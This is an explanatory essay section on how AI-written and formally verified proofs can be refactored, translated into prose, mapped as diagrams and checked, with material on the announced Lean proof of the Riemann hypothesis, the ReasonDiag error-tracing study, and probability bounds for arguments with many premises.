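Fu and colleagues tested this on AI-written proofs of problems from the Putnam, a math competition for undergraduates. For comparison, they had Claude Code refactor the same proofs using existing instructions. An AI judge scored the results for structure, readability, reuse, and the quality of the tactics and lemma statements.

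| | Existing instructions | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 96 older problems | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Words removed, 96 older problems | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Average score, 12 problems from 2025 | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| Words removed, 12 problems from 2025 | 8.3% | 4.5% |

On the 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor removed fewer words but scored higher, which supports the argument against using length as a target. The lemmas' statements improved most, which matters because readers can understand a lemma from its statement and skip its proof. But the scores are only moderately reliable. In a check on 28 problems, the judge and a human review agreed on which version was better 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

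Cleaning up AI-written code can also take more effort than it is worth. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians were already writing a formal proof of the eight-dimensional sphere-packing result when Math Inc. released its own in February 2026. They found it easier to throw away the AI-written code and do the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Math Inc.'s proof also had the lowest realized share of the collections in the table above.

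### Translating the code into prose

Even well-organized Lean code is hard for most mathematicians to read, so someone usually has to write the argument out in words. Biswal and colleagues did this without AI. They report that they had to understand the code, work out the ideas behind it, and then decide which details a reader could do without, which took much more than reformatting.

Their first theorem is an example of the kind of idea they were looking for. It concerns a list of polynomials that starts with 1 and 1. Each later polynomial is the previous one minus x times the one before that, so the next three are 1 − x, 1 − 2x and 1 − 3x + x². Dividing by one of these can give an infinite series, such as 1/(1 − 2x) = 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + ⋯. According to the theorem, each series in a family of more complicated quotients has coefficients that are, from some point on, either all zero or all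 positive.

The paper's explanation fits in a few lines. The first step is to cancel whatever the top and bottom have in common. If anything is left on the bottom, one of its roots is closer to zero than the others, and this root controls how the coefficients grow. For example, if the bottom is 1 − 2x, the root is 1/2, so the coefficients double each time. The top is positive at that root, so the coefficients must eventually be positive too. An expert could use this explanation to reconstruct most of the proof. The authors say that, at first glance, AxiomProver's proofs looked nothing like it.

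Lean can check a shortened or reorganized Lean file, but it can't check a translation into prose. The translator may introduce a mistake that isn't in the code, or write a different argument from the one Lean accepted. For example, the written and formal versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof give different arguments.

AI can also do this translation, with mixed results. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) finds the grammar and formatting of AI-written mathematics nearly flawless. But the text often dwells on trivial points and hurries past or even obscures the new and interesting ones. It also tends to lack an overview that would help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time.

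Tao adds that a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, it usually shows in the text, perhaps as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao calls this "natural friction", and readers can use it to see where to slow down. If an AI system removes it, the result is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes he made when he was younger and very frustrated with it. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

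AI-written proofs are not always badly explained. Tao also describes a test in which experts refereed four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems, grading both correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system's solution needed at most minor revisions. These solutions were presumably far shorter than the proofs that cause the most trouble.

A reader can ask a model to mark the hardest steps. The answer may be wrong, since models are unreliable at describing their own reasoning, but an expert can check it against the argument. The length of a step's Lean code is a less reliable sign of difficulty, because routine bookkeeping can take more lines than a new idea.

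### Linking the prose to the code

If the prose is linked to the code, a reader who doubts a sentence can look up the formal step behind it. The website *Reading policy · transparent coverage* has more than 8,000 theorem pages with explanations that cite the commands they cover. It warns that it groups commands only because they are consecutive, so a group may not be a real unit of the argument. Even with these links, somebody still has to judge whether each sentence matches the code.

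*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) goes further by running the formal proof on examples. One of its theorems is that if x is a whole number greater than 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. A reader can move a slider to x = 2, which breaks the condition. The page calculates that x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and marks the claims in the proof that fail. The conclusion fails because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and the first factor is 1 when x is 2.

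The system builds such a page from an ordinary written proof. Claude Code writes a Lean version with the same variable names and the same order, giving each written step its own block of named claims. Another model then links the sentences to the code. To find dependencies, the system compares the list of known facts before and after each Lean step. Finally, it runs the proof on a number the reader chooses and puts the computed values into the text. This works only if the Lean proof states its intermediate claims explicitly, so readers here need some of the claims that count as waste under Aryal's measure.

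Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the system with 16 computer science undergraduates. Each student studied one pair of theorems with it and another pair with a written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot, for 15 minutes each. Afterwards, with the proofs out of sight, they described one proof from each pair and answered questions.

An instructor compared pairs of descriptions without knowing which tool the students had used, and preferred those written with explorable proofs 77.5% of the time for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. On the remaining questions, which another grader marked from 0 to 3, the average score was 2.59 with explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. Students were no better at putting shuffled steps back in order with explorable proofs than with the chatbot, but there was little room for improvement because they ordered about 94% of pairs of steps correctly with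 both tools.

These differences are large for a small study, but all the proofs were correct, so the study measured understanding and not the ability to find mistakes. The proofs were also short and about numbers, which suits the method. On one of them, the system found 19 of the 22 dependencies between steps. In a further test, on the theorem that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd, the links between prose and code failed. The written proof factored n² − 1 into (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof substituted 2k + 1 for n. Longer AI-written proofs are likely to have many such mismatches, unless somebody writes the prose and the code together.

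### The Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through most of these methods within days of its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into one hard part and two that experts understand well. The hard part uses number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Analysis then shows that, given this limit, the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Finally, a symmetry of the function rules out real parts less than 1/2 for the zeros that the hypothesis is about, so they must all have real part exactly 1/2.

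The shorter proof from Sernau and colleagues comes in a compact edition and a readable one. Rubinstein gives their lengths as about 76,000 and 300,000 lines, down from about 17 million in the original. The readable edition is about four times as long, so here too the shortest code was not the clearest. At ten seconds a line, the readable edition would still take more than 800 hours to read once, or about five months of full-time work.

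Aryal found that naming repeated pieces would rarely halve a proof's length. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the reduction probably came from other changes, such as merging duplicate theorems or dropping material the result didn't need.

Rubinstein has also written a prose guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version appeared on November 21, a day after the proof, and had 164 pages. The latest, dated November 22, has 265. The guide covers only the zeta function, not the related functions in the generalized hypothesis, and is meant to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory.

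The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from three statements. Two are estimates that it proves from published theorems. The third, which it calls (M), is an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and seems to be the hard part of the proof. The guide shows that (M) follows from thirteen numbered hypotheses, but it doesn't fully prove any of them, so it doesn't prove (M). It works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written up.

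These gaps are in the readable guide, not in the Lean proof, so they don't cast doubt on the Riemann hypothesis. Someone working through the guide can follow the argument from the thirteen hypotheses to the conclusion, but has to rely on the Lean code for the hypotheses and check that each one, as worded in the guide, matches the meaning of the formal result behind it. The guide is much more useful because it states its gaps openly. A smoother text might have covered the hardest part too quickly, as Tao says AI-written mathematics often does, and left readers thinking they had understood it.

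### Is a correct proof enough?

Some mathematicians object to the Riemann proof even though it is correct. On the day the proof was released, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained that no human being could claim to understand it or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed the doubt about correctness by certifying the proof the next day, but the main objection applies even to a correct proof. The association values the hypothesis for guiding the development of large areas of mathematics, and argues that a proof nobody can read doesn't advance understanding in the same way.

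In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to calling it a proof. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, because it is meant to give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a reader can go through an ordinary proof alone and see that it works.

But a person who runs several kernels on the Lean code isn't taking Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the theorem either. They have to trust some software, but readers of ordinary proofs also rely on trust. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on one another for tools from outside their own fields, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A prose version of the original Riemann proof, at over 250,000 pages, might be intelligible line by line, but no one person could check it all. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger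 case about what people can learn from a proof, since running a kernel gives a mathematician no ideas to use on the next problem.

How much people need to understand a proof depends on what they want from it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A computer-checked proof of the hypothesis would establish those conclusions even if nobody understood it. But someone who wanted to extend the method, or learn from it about the primes, would still have most of the work to do.

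Tao had warned three months earlier that people might soon face this situation, with a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao describes solving a problem as only the first of five stages. People then have to verify the solution, explain it clearly, digest and accept it, and work it into the standard theory of the subject. In that last stage, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality and replace its first proof with the right one. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one AI can do least to speed up.

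The compact edition is some evidence against that last point. Cutting the proof to less than a hundredth of its length took five days with AI help, and simplifying a first proof is part of what Tao describes. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily the right one, and the other mathematicians who have to digest it can't read much faster than before. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write readable versions of them, let alone absorb them.

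Avigad and colleagues, who have long experience writing formal proofs, gave a partial answer to the critics in October, before the Riemann proof appeared. They agree that a formal proof nobody uses is worth little if the theorem was never in serious doubt, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. They see the Navier–Stokes result differently because the problem was open and the written proof was mostly incomprehensible, so the Lean code convinced people that the answer was right. The Riemann hypothesis was also open, so by the same reasoning its formal proof was worth having before anyone could explain it.

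They also think that formal proofs can help people understand mathematics, if the proofs are built to be used. A well-organized library would let mathematicians and AI systems try out generalizations and find connections between fields, with Lean checking each attempt, but a hurried one could waste millions of dollars and discourage anyone from doing the job properly. They name two examples of AI research done well: OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and earlier work by Anthropic on how densely the zeros of the zeta function can occur. Other mathematicians have since built on both.

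## Showing an argument as a diagram

Most arguments branch, but prose and code present them one line after another. A dependency graph like the one for the bathroom problem shows the branches. The reasons for each step are written outside the graph, so an arrow from "width = 5 ft" to "area = 50 sq ft" does not prove that the area is correct.

Some other diagrams are proofs in their own right. They come with rules for redrawing them, and each permitted redrawing is an inference.

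### Diagrams that work as proofs

The best-known examples are Venn diagrams, which use overlapping circles. The diagram below shows the argument that all whales are mammals and no mammals are fish, so no whales are fish. It has boxes instead of circles but works the same way. Every animal belongs in one of eight boxes, and #### means that a box is empty. An unmarked box may or may not contain animals.

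```
              NOT FISH                 FISH
        not mammal   mammal      mammal   not mammal
whale      ####                   ####       ####
other                             ####
```

The first premise empties the two boxes for whales that aren't mammals, and the second empties the two boxes for mammals that are fish. The conclusion doesn't mention mammals, so the next move is to erase that distinction by merging each "mammal" box with the "not mammal" box beside it. The rule is that a merged box keeps its mark only if both halves had one:

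```
         NOT FISH     FISH
whale                 ####
other
```

The remaining mark means that no whales are fish. Keeping a mark only when both halves of a box have it is safe, because a box is empty if both its halves are. Someone who kept the mark when only one half had it would have three marked boxes and would have to conclude that there are no whales and no fish.

This is rigorous because the marks have fixed meanings and the rules depend only on which boxes are marked, so a computer could check every move. In *The Logical Status of Diagrams* (1994), the logician Sun-Joo Shin set out rules for Venn's circles and proved that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Shin also proved that the rules can derive any conclusion that follows from the premises, provided the diagrams can express it.

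*String diagrams*, which physicists and computer scientists use for quantum processes among other things, work on the same principle. Boxes stand for operations, and strings carry the output of one operation to the next. One permitted move is to slide a box along its string:

```
--[f]--------          --------[f]--
                  =
--------[g]--          --[g]--------
```

The redrawing proves that the order of f and g doesn't matter when they act on separate things. André Joyal and Ross Street proved in *The Geometry of Tensor Calculus* (1991) that, for a broad class of these diagrams, sliding boxes and bending strings never changes what the diagram stands for.

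Pictures without proven rules can mislead even experts. In *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software*, Litterick, Vernitski and Woods (2026) mention Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for 11 years. They also give a small example from their own field. The numbers 0 to 3 run clockwise around a circle and again around a larger circle outside it, and a line joins each inner number to some outer number. The question is whether all the lines can avoid crossing.

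Checking the lines three at a time can miss a conflict among four. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 go to 0, 1, 0 and 1, any three of the lines can avoid one another, but all four can't. Two published papers overlooked this well-known exception and needed corrections.

To check the example in Lean, Litterick and colleagues had to replace the picture with a list of the lines' destinations. The lines can be drawn without crossing if the numbers in the list decrease at most once on the way round, counting the return from the last number to the first. In the list 0, 1, 0, 1 they decrease twice, which Lean confirmed by calculation. The researchers judged that proving a general theorem about such lists would take far too much work, but they were writing the code by hand, and AI has since made formal proofs much less work to write.

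### When a diagram saves work

Most diagrams of AI reasoning just map the argument, so they are useful only if they make it easier to check. *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, by Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon (1987), compares diagrams with lists of sentences that contain the same information. It divides the reader's work into searching for the facts needed for the next step, recognizing which rule applies to them, and drawing the inference. A good diagram makes the searching and recognizing easier, but drawing the inference takes about as much work as it does with a list.

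In one example, two weights hang from a system of ropes and three pulleys. With the written version, a solver who wants to know the forces on a pulley has to search a list of sentences for every mention of it. In a drawing, everything that touches the pulley is next to it, so the solver can start at the known weight and follow the rope.

But Larkin and Simon stressed that a drawing helps only if it groups the facts that people will use together and the reader knows what to look for. Someone who has never learned how ropes and pulleys work gets little from a picture of them.

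By this reasoning, a dependency graph should help when a step relies on lines 14 and 171 of a long argument, because the reader can follow the arrows straight to both. It should help much less when the whole argument fits in one paragraph, and it never helps the reader decide whether a step follows from the lines it relies on.

Some arguments also can't be drawn on a flat page without crossing arrows. If three premises each support the same three conclusions, for example, at least two of the nine arrows must cross. More generally, a graph with n nodes (where n is at least 3) can have at most 3n − 6 arrows without a crossing. So if the steps of an argument cite more than three earlier claims on average, some arrows must cross, and a reader has to trace tangled lines instead of searching a list.

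### A test with 125 students

Zhou and colleagues tested whether graphs help people find mistakes. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and dropped four who had answered suspiciously fast or slowly. The remaining 125 each checked ten solutions to school word problems, all presented in one randomly assigned format. One solution was correct, and the other nine each had a different type of planted error, such as a missing step, an invented fact or a wrong unit conversion. The students had no time limit. They judged whether each solution was right and, if not, named the wrong step.

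The formats were:

- **Plain text:** the solution in ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text:** the same steps, shown one at a time.
- **Code-like steps:** lines of simplified code that the student could step through, with the current value of each variable.
- **Graph:** nodes for quantities and arrows for the operations connecting them, with some text underneath.

The last three also had the problem and a summary of its facts alongside, and each quantity had its own colour throughout.

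| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, though the result for interactive text was only barely significant. The differences in time could easily be due to chance, since times within each group varied by about 40 seconds around the average.

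Students scored highest with the graph, but most of its advantage over plain text probably doesn't come from the arrows. Interactive text, which has no graph, beat plain text by 7.1 points in judging solutions and 13.2 points in finding the wrong step, compared with 12.1 and 19.1 points for the graph. The 5-point difference in judging solutions amounts to half a solution per student, and the differences between the three interactive formats were not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence for showing one step at a time, colouring the quantities and keeping the problem in view than for drawing a graph. Students were most satisfied with the graph, but they most wanted to study mathematics with interactive text.

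The accuracy figures are also easy to misread, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, which they worried would tire students. The rate of finding the wrong step is more informative, because students couldn't find that step just by rejecting every solution.

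The statistics also contain a mistake. The paper gives exactly the same overall test result for accuracy, for finding the wrong step, and for time, which can hardly be right for all three. The separate comparisons with plain text have different values, so they may be unaffected.

It is hard to know what would happen with longer arguments, because the solutions had only four to seven steps. At that length, a graph could save readers little searching and was unlikely to become tangled. The errors were also planted, and Roytburg and colleagues found that AI checkers did much worse on natural errors. Finally, Zhou and colleagues generated all four formats from the same tagged version of each solution, so the graph and the text had the same content. A reader who asks a model to turn a long trace into a graph can't be sure that the graph matches the trace.

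### Following an error through a trace

ReasonDiag is a tool for traces with dozens of steps to more than a hundred. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe how it finds errors and draws their effects:

1. It splits the trace into sentences, treats each as a step, and labels its role, such as planning, calculating or expressing doubt. It sets aside steps that make no checkable claim.
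2. For each remaining step, GPT-5 lists the earlier steps it relies on. These become the arrows.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about each step. It flags a step if the sources contradict it, disagree with one another or can't be found.
4. A model translates each step and its premises into logical formulas, and a program called a solver tests whether the step follows.

Suppose someone asks a model how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model dates the launch to 1992, then calculates 2025 − 1992. The solver should accept the calculation because it follows from the previous step. The fact-checker should flag 1992 as wrong, since the launch was in 1990.

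The main picture is a row of circles, one for each step. Wrong steps are red, and red arcs lead from them to the later steps they affect. Grey arcs lead back from a passage of doubt to what the model doubted. In a more detailed view, a green circle with a red outline is a step that seems right in itself but relies on a wrong one. In the question about the author of *The Hobbit*, the steps after the one that names the wrong author would be green with a red outline.

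One user, a mathematics undergraduate, tried the tool on a 97-step calculation. The final answer had a red outline, and she followed the red lines back to a step where the model needed to borrow one from the thousands but never reduced the thousands digit. Another user, reading a trace about baseball statistics, noticed that the model gave a figure with "I'm not sure" and later treated it as established. He also found a line of reasoning about another player that stopped without reaching a conclusion. Dead ends like this are easy to spot in a graph because no arrows lead from them to the answer.

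Ten people labelled the mistakes in 13 traces, which had 1,171 checkable steps in total. Chen and colleagues then used these labels to compare ReasonDiag's error detection with that of GPT-5, which was given a simple prompt to judge whether each step was wrong.

| Method | Wrong steps that it flagged | Flagged steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 66% | 43% |

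ReasonDiag missed fewer errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. It did worse than the simple prompt on a score that combines both columns (0.386 against 0.470). Chen and colleagues preferred to catch more errors and let people dismiss the false alarms, which is reasonable if dismissing them is quick.

The graph can make false alarms quicker to dismiss. About 44% of them followed from an earlier false alarm. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 = 15 − 6. The fact-checker found a similar but different claim on the web and flagged the statement as false, which led to a run of 18 flagged steps. A reader who follows the arcs back to that statement can dismiss the whole run.

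The evidence that the diagram helps people is weaker. Sixteen people used ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. But the study had no plain-text comparison, and it reports ratings and comments, not how many errors people found. Users rated the tool lower, at 5.44, for how clearly it showed errors spreading, which is its main purpose. Several complained about tangled lines, and one said that many crossings made it impossible to tell which nodes were connected. The tool lets users hide less important steps, and the researchers hope to merge simple steps into single nodes.

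### Arrows that don't match the argument

A model drawing a graph may leave out arrows or add false ones. ReasonDiag finds premises with a method from earlier researchers, who reported that it found 90% of them. Chen and colleagues did not measure this rate on their own traces. If each arrow has an independent 90% chance of appearing, a step that relies on three premises will have all three arrows only 73% of the time. If an arrow is missing, the graph won't show that a mistake in that premise affects the step.

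The 90% figure also doesn't measure invented arrows, which can be harder to notice. In the √2 proof with the planted gap, for example, a model might draw arrows from "m is even" and "n is even" to "contradiction", and the graph would look complete even though it has no node for the missing condition about lowest terms. Someone reading the prose can at least stop at the sentence with the gap and ask why it is true, but an arrow has no words to question.

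A reader can test a graph one node at a time by covering everything except the node and the claims that point to it. If the node's claim doesn't follow from those alone, either the step is wrong or an arrow is missing. If it does follow, the reader can remove the arrows one by one, and any arrow that makes no difference was unnecessary. Lamport's layout allows the same check in prose. Checking every node takes time, so it makes sense to start with those closest to the conclusion.

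Arrows can mean different things in similar-looking graphs, so it also helps to check what they represent. In a Bayesian network, they connect uncertain quantities, not claims and reasons. In a graph of Lean code, an arrow may mean that one file loads another, that one definition mentions another, or that a proof uses a theorem. Only the last kind of arrow shows a reason to believe a claim. Naskręcki (2026), whose website has browsable maps of computer-checked proofs, provides a separate graph showing how definitions use one another.

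A formal proof must give the proof checker a reason for every step, so software can identify exactly which theorems each proof uses and draw those links as arrows. Someone still has to decide how to group thousands or millions of theorems into a diagram that people can understand.

### Blueprints for formal proofs

Teams that formalize a large theorem often start with a *blueprint*. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes it as a map of every formalized statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another. Each node in the map is a small goal that a contributor can work on without understanding the rest.

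The prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger, had such a blueprint. Software engineers volunteered to prove individual nodes in a few free hours at the weekend. In June 2025, 57 young mathematicians spent five days at a workshop working on the remaining nodes, and Alex Kontorovich, who had designed the blueprint, added the last step.

A blueprint lets a reader see which parts are finished and look up the Lean theorem behind each node. Lean checks those theorems, but not necessarily the diagram. In the usual blueprint software, authors write the explanations and specify the arrows by hand, so an arrow can be wrong even when every theorem is correct.

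A map can also have many finished nodes without containing a complete proof. In October 2026, one of Naskręcki's projects had 245 computer-checked statements meant to help prove that √2 raised to the power √2 is irrational. Mathematicians proved this long ago, but the project's own proof was still incomplete.

AI agents need argument maps too. The agents working on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a shared graph of statements and their proofs. According to Columbia's DAPLab (2026), early attempts without such a graph failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and repeated one another's work.

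The Fermat graph also let people set aside results that the final theorem didn't need. According to a report by Anthropic, the platform had about 30,300 proved theorems at the end, and the final theorem used 29,511 of them. A mistake in any of the other 800 or so wouldn't affect the final theorem.

### Maps of the Riemann proof

People published several maps of the Riemann proof within days of its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities did not give any of these maps as grounds for certifying the proof. The maps are for people who want to find their way around it.

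The online atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into 14 components and links them to 107 named pieces of the Lean code. Rubinstein counts 1,484,729 such pieces in the whole proof, so the atlas links to about one in 14,000.

The most useful part of *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* may be its two "verified cuts". A cut separates the end of the argument from everything before it. One cut makes the hard estimate about primes an explicit assumption, and two kernels confirm that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. A reader can rely on that part of the map without knowing how to prove the estimate. Anyone with a long formal proof could do the same by choosing a place to divide it, listing the claims that the second part takes from the first, and having a computer check that the second part needs nothing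 else.

The cuts don't check the estimate. The atlas relies on the kernels' acceptance of the complete proof for that, and its author individually checked only some of the pieces behind the estimate. The kernels also can't check whether the 14 components describe the proof well. A diagram can also make a claim look more settled than it is. For example, the thirteen unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide would look like any other boxes in a diagram unless somebody marked them.

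Another site, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows all 175,187 modules in a *treemap*, a large rectangle divided into smaller ones. Each smaller rectangle represents a module, and its area shows the module's size. Clicking on a rectangle opens the module's code. On an ordinary high-definition screen, a module gets about 12 pixels on average, so readers can see which parts of the proof take up the most space but have to zoom in for anything else.

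The treemap's data can answer some questions about the code, such as which modules are never imported. An online commenter had reported that 204 modules were not referred to anywhere, but according to the site, every module except the one with the final theorems is imported by at least one other. The commenter may have been counting something different, since a module can import another without using anything in it. For the same reason, a graph of imports can't show which theorems the conclusion needs.

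The treemap's labels are less reliable than its counts. A program assigns each module to an area of mathematics, and its assignments agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. Readers can also highlight where each step of Alpöge's outline seems to be in the code. These matches come from another person's search and partial reading of the files. The site calls them "one reader's interpretation" and grades the strength of each match. The site ran no proof checks of its own.

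In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares five formal proofs by drawing each as a path among 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covers the most fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields, the highest share of the five. Zador takes this as support for the view that AI proofs range more widely than human ones. He warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the analysis was automated, but a tidy map may not make such reasons for doubt obvious.

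The warning matters because Zador sorts whole files into fields, mostly by their names. If 10% of files are in the wrong field, a link between two files that belong to the same field will appear to cross fields about 19% of the time, since either file may be misplaced. Links within one file can never appear to cross fields. The Riemann proof is split into unusually many files, averaging about 100 lines each, so some of its apparent range could come from how Claude divided the code.

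## Checking reasoning that deals in probabilities

Lean, or a careful reader working through numbered steps, can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but neither check measures how likely the premises are. This seldom matters in mathematics, because the premises are axioms or proved theorems. But an argument about whether a company will fail, or whether a drug caused a side effect, usually starts from premises that are only probably true. A reader can accept each premise as probably true and every step as valid, and the conclusion can still be more likely false than true.

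### How likely several premises are together

Suppose an argument needs five premises and each is 90% likely. Imagine ten equally likely cases, with each premise false in exactly one of them. In the diagram, x marks a false premise:

```
             Failures spread out     Failures together
Premise A    x . . . . . . . . .     x . . . . . . . . .
Premise B    . x . . . . . . . .     x . . . . . . . . .
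Premise C    . . x . . . . . . .     x . . . . . . . . .
Premise D    . . . x . . . . . .     x . . . . . . . . .
Premise E    . . . . x . . . . .     x . . . . . . . . .
```

All five premises are true in five cases out of ten (50%) on the left and in nine out of ten (90%) on the right. These are the limits, because the five failures can fall in at most five different cases and must fall in at least one. If the premises are independent, the p^n formula applies and gives 59%.

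The same reasoning works for any number of premises. The chance that they are all true is at most the probability of the least likely one. It is at least 1 minus the sum of their chances of being false, or zero if that sum is more than 1.

| Premises | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 at 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
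| 20 at 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

*Degradation in Probability Logic*, by Wallmann and Kleiter, studies how adding premises can make a conclusion less precise, as it does between the first two rows. Someone who has confirmed that each of twenty premises is 95% likely still knows almost nothing about whether all twenty are true. That depends on whether the premises tend to be false together, which nobody can find out by examining them one at a time.

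### Adams's theorem and the lottery paradox

The philosopher Ernest Adams turned these limits into a rule about conclusions. Call the probability that a claim is false its *uncertainty*, U. If a conclusion C follows from premises P₁ to Pₙ, then

U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof of this bound to Patrick Suppes in 1966. If five premises are each 90% likely, the conclusion is at least 50% likely. It may be much more likely, since a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false.

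Adams and Levine write in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if an argument needs all of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Twenty necessary premises that are each 95% probable, or a hundred that are each 99% probable, therefore guarantee nothing about the conclusion, because their uncertainties add up to 100%.

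The *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in the 1960s, is an example of this worst case. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% likely, and so is the same claim about every other ticket. Together, these thousand premises imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. A reader who checks the premises separately will accept all of them, and the inference is valid. A stricter standard for accepting premises doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a large enough lottery under any standard short of certainty.

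Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each claim that a particular ticket will lose has an uncertainty of 0.1%. These uncertainties add up to 100%, so by Adams's theorem the conclusion that every ticket will lose could have no chance of being true, which is the case here. Multiplying the probabilities would give 37%, which is far too high because the tickets aren't independent. If the first 999 lose, the last one must win.

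Arguments with some redundancy are much less vulnerable to errors in their premises. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong.

A refined version of the theorem, also explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives such premises less weight. It divides each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would make the argument invalid. In the survey, that group has 30 members. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainty of "at least 600" is at most 629 × 1% ÷ 30, or about 21%.

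If the errors are also independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a billion. The improvement from 21% comes entirely from assuming independence, which is a claim about the world rather than a matter of logic. Adams and Levine call an argument *deceptively deductive* if it is logically valid but would give its conclusion no support without such an assumption.

### Counting the same evidence twice

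A false assumption of independence can be very hard to see in prose. Here is a short argument that a model might write:

> About one in five rumours of a factory closing turns out to be true. The *Herald* reported on Monday that the Elm Street factory will close, and the *Courier* reported the same on Tuesday. Each report is four times as likely if the factory is closing as if it isn't. The two reports therefore multiply the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so the factory is 80% likely to close.

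A reader can confirm that both reports exist, that each paper is about as reliable as the argument assumes, and that the arithmetic is right. But the paragraph leaves out where the *Courier* got its story. If the *Courier* copied it from the *Herald*, its report adds no evidence, so the odds that the factory will close rise only from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance.

In a Bayesian network, the author has to decide what each report depends on:

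```
   Separate reporting                 Copying

    factory closing               factory closing
      |         |                        |
      v         v                        v
   Herald    Courier                  Herald
   report    report                   report

|

v
                                      Courier
                                      report
```

Each quantity also has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. On the left, the *Courier* runs the story 80% of the time if the factory is closing and 20% of the time if it isn't. On the right, the *Courier* runs it whenever the *Herald* does and never otherwise.

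The truth may lie in between. Suppose the *Courier* sometimes copies whatever the *Herald* did and otherwise does its own reporting:

| Chance that the *Courier* copied | Chance that the factory is closing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

A shared source weakens an argument that counts two reports from it as separate evidence for the same claim. But it can help when an argument needs several premises to all be true. If five such premises are each 90% likely and all come from one reliable database, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance that all five are true may be close to 90%, instead of the 59% it would be if they were independent.

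### Checking an argument with a network

A reader can check a probabilistic argument in five steps:

1. List the uncertain quantities, including any that the text only mentions in passing.
2. Draw an arrow from each quantity to the ones that depend directly on it.
3. Question each missing arrow.
4. Put in the probabilities and vary them one at a time.
5. See which changes move the answer, and look for better evidence about those inputs.

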